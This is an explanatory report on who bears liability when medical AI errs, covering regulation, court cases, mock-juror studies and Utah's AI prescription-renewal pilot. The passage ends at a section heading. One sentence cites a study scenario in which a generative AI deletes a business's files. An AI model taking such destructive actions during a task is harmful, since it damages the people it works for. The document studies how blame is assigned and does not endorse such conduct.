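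The physician may not be the only defendant. A hospital may be liable for its employees and for contractors it presents as its own staff, and many US physicians are contractors. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers may be liable for a defective design or a missing warning, and hospitals for introducing or supervising AI carelessly. But to win against the developer, the patient generally has to show what was wrong with the software, which may be harder than showing that a physician ignored a symptom such as a swollen leg.

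### What regulators assume when they approve medical software

A company that wants approval for a medical device has to state its intended use, including what the device is for and who will use it, and regulators assess the device for that use. Suppose a regulator has approved software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to examine. A clinic that lets the software issue reports alone is using it in a way the regulator never assessed. If the software then misses a tumour, the manufacturer can argue that the clinic misused it.

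Hashimoto and colleagues describe a framework the FDA proposed in 2019 that grades software by how serious the patient's condition is and how important the software's output is to the decision. Software that diagnoses or treats a critical illness faces stricter requirements than software that only informs a clinician. The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law from 2016, exempts some software from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations and do not need to rely mainly on them. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to include a clinician in the product's description, even if the software could do the task alone.

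EU rules also become stricter as the possible harm increases. According to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (Agkatsev, Templeton and colleagues, 2026), diagnostic software is at least class IIa, so an outside body must assess it before it goes on sale. It is class IIb if it could lead to serious deterioration or surgery, and class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm.

A physician who asks a general-purpose chatbot for a diagnosis has less to cite in their defense in court, because no regulator has assessed the chatbot for that use. Approved software may do much of a physician's work but still depend on a physician. Manatt Health reports that in June 2026 the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for an AI that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their doses, but only within limits their clinician has set.

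Hashimoto and colleagues warn that developers design surgical AI assuming surgeons will examine its output critically, but that surgeons can come to rely on it too much. The approval of a device may then depend on a clinician's check that weakens once hospitals start using the device.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* (2023), the Alabama Supreme Court considered how far a contract can leave responsibility with physicians. According to the judgment, published by Justia, the software applied a researcher's screening protocols rather than learning from data, but an AI company could use the same kind of contract.

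In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, for heart tests. His father had died the previous December of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic belonged to two family physicians, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, and offered up to 31 tests under a licence from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff took the measurements, and HeartWise staff entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. No independent physician reviewed the report before HeartWise returned it to the clinic.

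The report listed the ultrasound measurements of Sampson's heart as normal. Saylor had read the electrocardiogram and found it normal too, but he testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him in September that he was healthy. He collapsed and died 17 days later. An autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital condition in which the heart muscle thickens.

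His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the physicians. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial, and she appealed.

| Claim | Supreme Court's ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Rejected | Interpreting the tests was the physicians' job, and she had no evidence that HeartWise did its own job badly |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Can continue | A jury could find that claims on its website helped persuade Sampson to go |
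| Negligence by the clinic and physicians | Can continue | They had never asked the trial court to rule on it |
| Fraud by the clinic | Rejected | She had no evidence that the material in its waiting room changed his decision |

Under the licence agreement, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise argued that its software was a tool like an X-ray, which physicians order and interpret. Alicia Sampson replied that an error in the report could foreseeably injure a patient. She cited an Alabama case in which a vending machine electrocuted a child and the court held that the machine's distributor could owe a duty to people outside the contract.

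The court accepted that an error in the report could injure a patient. But the agreement made HeartWise responsible only for supplying the software, entering the data correctly and returning the report. Although the agreement did not bind the patient, who had never signed it, it mattered because it set out what HeartWise had undertaken to do. Alicia Sampson neither alleged nor had evidence that HeartWise had entered the data wrongly or that its protocols were inaccurate.

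Her own expert, a cardiologist, also weakened the claim by testifying that the program suited people in their fifties and by blaming the clinic, rather than HeartWise, for using it on a man of 29. Her allegations concerned medical care, which falls under Alabama's malpractice statute, but both sides accepted that the statute does not cover HeartWise.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. This was only part of the court's reasoning, and the article omits the fraud claim, which survived. The court did not decide whether the physicians were negligent, whether HeartWise's advertising was false, or whether a developer must compensate a patient when its protocols are wrong. A patient who could prove that an AI had misread a scan would have a much stronger case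 against the developer than Alicia Sampson had.

### Laws that require a human decision

Some governments have gone beyond general licensing and malpractice law and written rules specifically for AI.

| Place | What the human must do | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Stay within their licence, review records that AI creates and tell patients | September 2025 |
| Illinois | Conduct the therapy and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts | August 2025 |
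| European Union | Oversee high-risk AI, with the training and authority to intervene | August 2027 in the original timetable |
| Japan | Make the final diagnosis, using AI only as a tool | 2018 |
| China | Write online prescriptions personally | 2022 |

US states have been strictest about mental health. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, a therapist may use AI for support tasks such as note-taking, but keeps "full responsibility" for its output. The AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The Act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so these limits do not seem to apply to psychiatrists, although malpractice law does.

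*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but some of these states' laws fall short of a ban. According to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), Tennessee prohibits AI that companies present as a qualified mental health professional, which is narrower than a ban on AI therapy. Vermont lets professionals use AI if they review and approve the services, and it also allows therapeutic software that a professional has prescribed or recommended.

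Manatt Health reports that Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota passed laws in 2026 that stop insurers from using AI alone to refuse coverage for care. The laws apply to refusals, so AI may still be able to approve coverage without a human.

None of this changes who compensates an injured patient. State legislators introduced about 20 bills on AI liability in 2026 but had passed none by late July. One of the bills would have made excessive reliance on AI a form of malpractice.

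Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include most medical AI, so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Agkatsev and colleagues explain that hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. This comes close to requiring a human backup, but the Act does not require a physician to approve every result. A hospital might therefore comply by having someone monitor the system as a whole, and that person could notice a rising error rate without being able to prevent harm to an individual patient.

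The date the duties take full effect is also uncertain. Agkatsev and colleagues give August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Agkatsev and colleagues conclude that physicians meanwhile bear the ultimate responsibility for using AI in medicine.

According to Ueda and colleagues, Japan's health ministry said in a 2018 notice that AI is a tool that assists physicians, who remain responsible for the final diagnosis. They imagine a physician who suspects an abnormality on a scan but drops the finding because the AI does not detect one. Under the notice, the physician should have reached their own conclusion. The patient would also find it harder to sue the supplier in Japan than in the EU, because Japan's strict product liability law generally does not cover software that a company provides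 online.

Ueda and colleagues doubt, however, that a supplier can protect itself just by stating in its terms that the physician makes the final judgement. The supplier may also have to explain how accurate the system is and what to do when the system and the physician disagree. They think Japan should reconsider whether "tool" is still the right description, because AI now influences decisions far more than it did in 2018.

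China has the most direct rule on prescribing. The National Health Commission's 2022 rules on online care require the physician who sees the patient to write the prescription, and forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. A service like the planned final phase of the one Utah is testing would break that rule if a Chinese hospital offered it online. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) explains that liability for injuries depends on fault, and that courts compare the physician's treatment with what a similar physician would have done.

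A physician can also be at fault for failing to inform a patient. In one Chinese case that Zhang describes, a hospital competently removed a lump from a patient's eye but had not clearly warned that an eyelid muscle might rupture. The court found that the hospital had wronged the patient by taking away the chance to refuse. A patient who was not told that AI was used might make a similar argument, even if the treatment was sound. Texas requires practitioners to disclose when they use AI for diagnosis, whereas Japan has no clearly established duty to explain AI's role.

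### Should physicians answer for outputs they cannot check?

In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI they used as intended harms patients. Bettelheim describes two of the situations behind this demand. An AI might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician might have no way to check the information it used. Or an AI that sorts incoming patients might judge a case to be minor without the attending doctor knowing.

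It seems unfair to blame physicians in such cases, because they have the licence and authority to correct the error but do not know it exists. They are like a remote supervisor who remains responsible for an aircraft after its data link has failed.

Physicians remain legally responsible partly because they have a defence if no competent colleague would have noticed the problem. But they may have to spend years establishing that defence in court.

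A stronger reply is that physicians can check a good deal without understanding how the software works, including whether a regulator has approved it for the purpose, whether it suits the patient and whether its conclusion fits what they see in the examination. Ueda and colleagues argue that the standard of care should include this kind of oversight, along with enough skill to make a diagnosis without AI. The cardiologist's criticism of the Alabama clinic concerned such a check. A physician could have asked, without seeing HeartWise's code, whether a program for people in their fifties suited a 29-year-old whose father had died of a heart defect. Physicians would have less reason to make these checks if they were immune from liability whenever software contributed to an injury.

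This reply is strongest when physicians choose the tool and decide when to use it. It is weaker when a hospital requires them to use a system they had no part in selecting, which is one reason the AMA wants hospitals to be responsible for tools they require. It hardly works for AI that sorts incoming patients, because the threat of a lawsuit cannot make physicians more careful about patients they do not know are waiting.

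## Do jurors and the public blame the human for the machine's errors?

Mock jurors seem to blame a physician more for overruling a machine that was right than for making the same mistake as the machine. That gives a human backup a reason to go along with the machine even when they think it is wrong. If no human was in control, people put more blame on the machine and its maker, but some also blame the passenger or the victim. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who read short written cases, because courts have decided few real cases.

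### A radiologist who missed what the AI found

In May 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published an experiment with 1,334 US adults in the journal *NEJM AI*. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, counting a "no" as siding with the patient.

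| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and only 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the abnormality in every version. When the radiologist had overruled a correct AI alarm, the share of people siding with the patient was higher than with no AI, by 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. About 130 people read each version, so the true difference for the bleed could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 28 points. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, the share was slightly lower than with no AI, but that difference could easily be chance.

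The jurors had some reason to judge the radiologist more harshly after an alarm, because an alarm is a reason to look again. But they knew that this alarm was correct, which the radiologist didn't know. Learning that half of the AI's alarms were false changed the jurors' judgments a lot in the bleed case but only a little in the cancer case, so a radiologist could not count on that statistic as a defence.

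The 1% error rate also helped the radiologist, even though such a low rate makes the AI look good. Perhaps jurors reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if such an accurate system missed it. Bernstein offers another explanation in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, suggesting that people think of AI as "magic" and have more sympathy for radiologists once they hear that it makes mistakes.

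The team's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had reported none. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 people (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (53%) did when the radiologist had read it twice.

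As AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out, the second figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist with no AI. (The same article reverses the finding in one paragraph, but its counts are right.)

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. That explanation doesn't fit the case well, because the radiologist had rejected the machine's finding. Jurors more likely gave the radiologist who read the scan twice credit for the extra effort, or for forming an opinion independently. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, because that radiologist did both. If only effort matters, two readings after the alarm would protect the radiologist just as well.

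### What it costs to overrule the AI

These shares imply a rough financial incentive for radiologists. Suppose the award for a missed bleed is $1 million, every injured patient sues, and the radiologist's chance of losing equals the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient. A missed bleed would then cost the radiologist an average of $563,000 with no AI, $500,000 if the AI also missed it, and $729,000 if the radiologist overruled a correct alarm.

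If the AI flags a scan that the radiologist is 99% sure is normal, overruling the alarm has an expected cost of 1% of $729,000, or $7,290. Even for a radiologist who is 99.9% sure, the expected cost is $729. Asking for another scan or a second opinion may take the radiologist a few minutes, so a radiologist who cared only about lawsuits would act on almost every alarm.

Most of that incentive would exist without AI. A radiologist with the same 1% doubt and no AI would face an expected cost of $5,630, which is why fear of lawsuits already leads to extra tests. The jurors' reaction to the overruled alarm raises that cost by $1,660, or 29%.

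The effect is weaker when the AI finds nothing. A radiologist who still suspects a bleed is safest reporting it. But if they don't report it and there was a bleed, the expected cost is $500,000 instead of $563,000, and only $340,000 if jurors hear how rarely the AI's all-clear results are wrong. In both cases, the jurors' answers make it less costly to agree with the AI.

That weakens the human backup, because a radiologist who acts on every alarm never corrects a false one. Suppose the AI flags bleeds on 100 scans that the radiologist considers normal, and 95 of them are normal. Acting on all 100 alarms catches five bleeds and sends 95 patients for unnecessary checks. That may be worthwhile if the checks are quick and harmless. It is less clearly worthwhile for a suspected stroke, because a false alarm could delay the clot-dissolving drug that a patient with a clot and no bleed needs quickly.

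In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird similarly argues that radiologists tend to agree with the AI because wrongly overruling it can count against them later, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of the follow-up. A patient harmed by a false alarm might also sue, but neither experiment tested jurors' views on that. Physicians have insurance, so few would pay a $1 million award themselves, but their hospital or insurer could still press them to follow the AI.

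### Following the AI's unusual advice

Legal scholars had feared that malpractice law, which favours standard care, would punish physicians for following an AI's unusual advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in March 2020 on a sample chosen to represent US adults (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as large, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

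Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They added German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, not juries.

| Dose the physician gave | Had the AI recommended it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
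|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Five times larger | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Five times larger | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

Comparing physicians who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, the AI's support raised a physician's rating by 1.22 points for either dose, more than the 0.68 points gained by giving the standard dose. Among US adults in 2023, the two effects were smaller, at 0.42 and 0.29 points. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the researchers also recruited from a different panel in 2023 and excluded nearly half of the US participants, compared with about a third in 2020.

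The treatment always caused harm, so a physician who accepted the AI's advice had followed bad advice. Participants still judged that physician more leniently, on the whole, than one who had rejected good advice. This fits the radiology results, but Tobia and colleagues did not test a version without AI, so they could not show whether using AI raises or lowers a physician's risk overall.

In a 2025 opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Christopher Myers and two colleagues cite research in which people consistently saw physicians as the most liable party when care involving AI went wrong, ahead of health care organisations, AI vendors and regulators. They argue, as Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) explains, that this puts an almost "superhuman" burden on physicians, who must work out when to trust a system whose reasoning they cannot see. The mock-juror experiments support the point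 about the burden but not the ranking, because they asked participants only about the physician, not about the hospital or the software company.

### From mock jurors to real juries

Real jurors hear experts from both sides and then argue with one another, whereas these participants read a few paragraphs and answered alone. More than half of them sided with the patient even when the case involved no AI, although physicians win most malpractice trials in the United States, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose at trial. The differences between versions of a case are more useful, because all the versions shared the same artificial setting.

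Deliberation could make those differences larger. If twelve jurors formed their first opinions independently, at the rates in the brain-bleed case, about 92% of juries would start with a majority for the patient if the radiologist had overruled an AI alarm, compared with 56% if there was no AI. Juries often reach the verdict that most of their members favored at the start, so the gap in verdicts could be about twice the gap in individual jurors' opinions. But a good expert witness might persuade jurors that most radiologists would have ignored the alarm, which could remove the gap.

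Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but the experiments may still be relevant because, as Tobia and colleagues note, both sides negotiate with the likely verdict in mind. A radiologist's insurer might therefore offer more money if the records show that the radiologist overruled an alarm, even if no jury has yet decided such a case.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can take the blame for a machine's failure even when they had little control over it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human.

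Her aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot wrongly pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The Airbus's controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. When the nose was very high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

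French investigators blamed a combination of causes, but US news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also points out that, under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a bad handover is recorded as the pilot's failure.

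The pilots did make a fatal mistake, and Elish accepts that they should have had the knowledge and time to recover. But she argues that because of automation, the two junior pilots had little practice in flying by hand, and then they had to take over at the worst moment. That is a good reason to blame the airline and the designers as well, though the pilots still bear some of the blame.

Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and plaintiffs and the press blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish thinks this happened partly because the technician could not have known about the fault, and partly because investigators had months to find it before the public heard. Courts can also penalize the airline rather than the crew. In September 2026, France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger*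 (2026) reported that a Paris court had fined the airline Swiftair €225,000 for involuntary manslaughter over a 2014 crash that killed all 116 people on board. As on Flight 447, ice had blocked sensors and the crew did not recover from a stall. But the pilots had died, so the court could not have punished them.

When the operator survives, the result can be different. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over, had been looking down, possibly at a television programme. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Unlike someone blamed for a machine they couldn't control, the driver probably could have prevented the death, but Uber also had control.

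Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and draws on a few well-known accidents, so it cannot show how often operators get more than their share of the blame. Experiments can test this more directly by varying who was in control.

### When no human was in control

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge cars that had killed a pedestrian. In one experiment, every driver, human or machine, failed to swerve. The machine's average blame rating was 75.6 when it drove alone, 59.5 when it drove with a human monitoring it, and 48.5 when it was monitoring a human driver. The machine therefore received less blame for the same error when it shared control with a human who also failed to swerve. The researchers combined the ratings for the car and its maker, so these figures don't show whether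 people blamed one more than the other.

When one driver was on a safe course and the other wrongly intervened, people blamed the one who intervened, and they blamed a machine about as much as a human. The moral crumple zone may therefore arise only when the human also makes a mistake. Such a mistake is easy to make when the human's job is to notice faults in an aircraft that almost never has any.

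If people judged air taxis the same way, a company could escape some blame by employing a remote supervisor, even one who could do little to help. Suppose a supervisor watching three aircraft fails to notice a fault in one of them. The public might blame the supervisor for not acting, and blame the company less than if nobody had been watching. This is an extrapolation from cars, and people may be more forgiving of someone watching several aircraft at once.

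Regulators can also receive more of the blame. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash by an autonomous vehicle than for one by a human driver. In other research it reviews, people assigned some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated vehicles, partly because they expected occupants to foresee possible harm. An air taxi passenger who had read about earlier accidents might be blamed for the same reason.

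Blame for the machine itself creates a further problem, because nobody can collect damages from software. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 US adults divide the fault in cases involving generative AI, such as a system that deleted a business's files. About 36% gave the AI itself some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide it again. Three participants who had given identical first answers did so in quite different ways:

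| Share of the fault | Victim | Company that deployed the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, first participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant moved all of the AI's share of the blame to the company. The second divided it among the others in proportion to their existing shares, and the third shifted blame to the victim and the user. In 73% of the answers that had included blame for the AI, participants moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user. Much of this was proportional division, but in 27% the victim or user received more than a proportional share.

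These shifts can cost a victim money. In most US states, a victim's own fault reduces their compensation, so the third participant's change would take $15,000 from a victim who had lost $100,000. In the few states that give nothing to a victim who is even slightly at fault, the victim would get nothing under either answer.

None of the cases involved an aircraft or a clinic. The closest was a harmful weight-loss plan, for which fewer than 10% of the answers assigned any fault to the AI, perhaps because the researchers had written the case so that the company did not cause the harm. A patient who uses medical AI without a clinician is often both the user and the victim. If the software renews a dangerous prescription after the patient forgot to mention another medicine, jurors might divide the fault between only the patient and the company, and any share they assigned to the patient would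 reduce the patient's compensation.

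## Where does AI already diagnose or prescribe without a physician, and who carries the risk?

In the United States, software has diagnosed diabetic eye disease without a physician since 2018, and its maker accepts liability for its errors. Prescribing is less autonomous. Utah began a trial of AI prescription renewals in January 2026, but seven months later a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

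### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness, and people often notice nothing until the damage is advanced. Doctors therefore advise most people with diabetes to have their eyes examined about once a year, but many never make the extra appointment with a specialist.

Primary care clinics can use LumineticsCore to test for diabetic retinopathy. IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, first sold the software as IDx-DR, and the FDA authorised it in April 2018 for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. A member of the clinic's staff photographs both eyes, and the software gives a result within minutes, without a specialist looking at the photographs first. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should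 be tested again in 12 months.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. Staff who had never photographed eyes took the pictures for the software to analyse after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's results. The comparison was demanding because the experts had better images than the software did.

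Among the 819 people with complete results, the software detected 87.2% of those who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. Both figures exceeded the minimums the researchers had set in advance, 85% and 82.5%. Abràmoff founded the company, which also paid for the trial, but the reading centre's grading makes the results harder to dismiss for that reason.

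About 24% of the people in the trial had more than mild retinopathy. In a clinic where fewer patients have it, the same accuracy gives a different mix of errors:

| Share of patients with the disease | Cases detected per 1,000 patients | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24%, as in the trial | 209 | 31 | 71 |
| 10% | 87 | 13 | 84 |

At 10%, about half of the positive results are false alarms. A specialist can correct those, though each requires an appointment. Nobody corrects the missed cases, because patients with negative results do not see a specialist. The next yearly test may catch them, and retinopathy usually worsens slowly. But that test is not an independent check, since the same software may miss the same kind of damage again.

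The AI test misses 13% of cases, but many patients would otherwise have no examination at all. In a 2024 randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues offered half of them the AI test during a routine clinic visit and referred the others to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the test, while only 22% of the others had their eyes examined within six months. A test that finds 87% of cases and reaches everyone will find far more disease than a perfect examination that reaches 22%. The benefit still depends on patients getting follow-up care, and 64% of those whom the AI told to see a specialist did so.

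### What the maker's promise covers

Abràmoff, Tobey and Char (2020), in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, argue that the maker of an autonomous system should be liable for harm caused by its output when a clinic uses it properly and for its approved purpose. Digital Diagnostics says it accepts this liability and carries malpractice insurance, and the AMA asks other makers of autonomous AI to do the same. The promise makes commercial as well as ethical sense, because a family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs has little reason to buy the software if a missed case could lead to a malpractice claim against them.

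The clinic still carries some risk. If the software correctly detects retinopathy but the clinic never tells the patient, who then loses sight in one eye, the clinic would be the obvious defendant. The same is probably true if the clinic uses the software on someone already diagnosed with retinopathy, since the FDA did not authorise that use.

The promise may also protect patients less than it seems to. The FDA authorised the software knowing that it missed about one case in eight, so a missed case does not by itself show that the company was careless or the product defective. A patient would probably need further evidence, such as proof that a software update had made the system worse.

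No patient's claim over a missed diagnosis appears to have reached a published judgment, though claims could have settled privately. Low use may be part of the reason. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found about 15,000 insurance claims for autonomous retinopathy tests from competing products between 2018 and mid-2023. The data did not cover every insurer, and use has probably grown since. But about 38 million Americans have diabetes, so these tests were still rare five years after the first was authorised.

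### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In Europe, a company can sell software that issues some X-ray reports by itself. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained EU certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports on a chest X-ray only if it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reports on all the others.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of AI software on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images (99.1%), while radiologists had identified 72% in their original reports. It would have cleared 130 images without a radiologist, and 120 of those were normal.

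About 1 in 13 of the software's "normal" reports would have been wrong, even though it missed fewer than 1% of abnormal images. Most patients in the study had something abnormal on their X-ray, and the software cleared so few images that ten mistakes made up a noticeable share of them. One of the ten missed abnormalities was critical. The software would have reduced the number of images radiologists had to read by only about 8%. Because the study used past X-rays, it shows what the software could have done, not how many hospitals let it report alone.

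### How Utah's AI renews a prescription

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which the state and Doctronic signed in October 2025, sets out how the software renews a prescription. A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks the medicine against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

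The software refers the case to a physician if the answers conflict, the case is complicated, or the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal.

The list of about 190 medicines includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as birth control. It leaves out controlled drugs, injections and short courses of antibiotics. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. But the memo proposes that patients have current laboratory results on file before renewing the blood thinner apixaban or the blood pressure pill chlorthalidone, so the list was evidently less cautious than the memo describes.

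The trial has three phases, in which physicians do less and less:

| Phase | When a physician reviews a renewal | How many renewals a physician reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One | Before it reaches the pharmacy | All |
| Two | After the AI has issued it | All, for the next 1,000 patients |
| Three | After the AI has issued it | 5–10% each month |

The signed agreement required physicians to check the first 250 patients in total before phase two. The state has since tightened this rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines moves to phase two separately, after physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has given its approval. If the groups match the classes in the agreement's drug list, which has at least nine, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the AI can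 renew every medicine on the list by itself.

Review in phase two can still prevent harm that develops slowly, but it may come too late for a patient who took a blood thinner the night before and is already bleeding.

### Did physicians agree with the AI 91% or 97% of the time?

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

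A second physician then looked at those disputed cases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, in 97% of cases at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate. Out of every 100 requests, the results were therefore roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 65.5 |
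| AI recommended renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 4.3 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 2.2 |
| AI escalated, and the physician thought this was appropriate | 19.3 |
| AI escalated, and the physician thought this was too cautious | 8.7 |

The 91% better measures how often a physician agrees with the AI. The 97% also counts renewals that a second physician approved after the first had disagreed with the AI, but no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. A second physician would probably have questioned some of those. The share of renewals that both physicians would approve cannot be higher than 91%, and may well be lower.

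The second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so the 9% disagreement rate is not necessarily its error rate. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the licensing board, that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. About three months into the trial, the Utah Department of Commerce had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements up to then as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk".

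A more serious problem is that the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask a patient about black stools, which can signal internal bleeding, the physician might approve the renewal without knowing anything was wrong, and the AI and physician would be counted as agreeing. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

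Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines, because physicians had found 31% of the escalations too cautious. That would save some patients time, but physicians would also see fewer cases once the company reaches phase three, so a change that looks harmless in phase one could matter a good deal later.

### What 250 reviewed cases can prove

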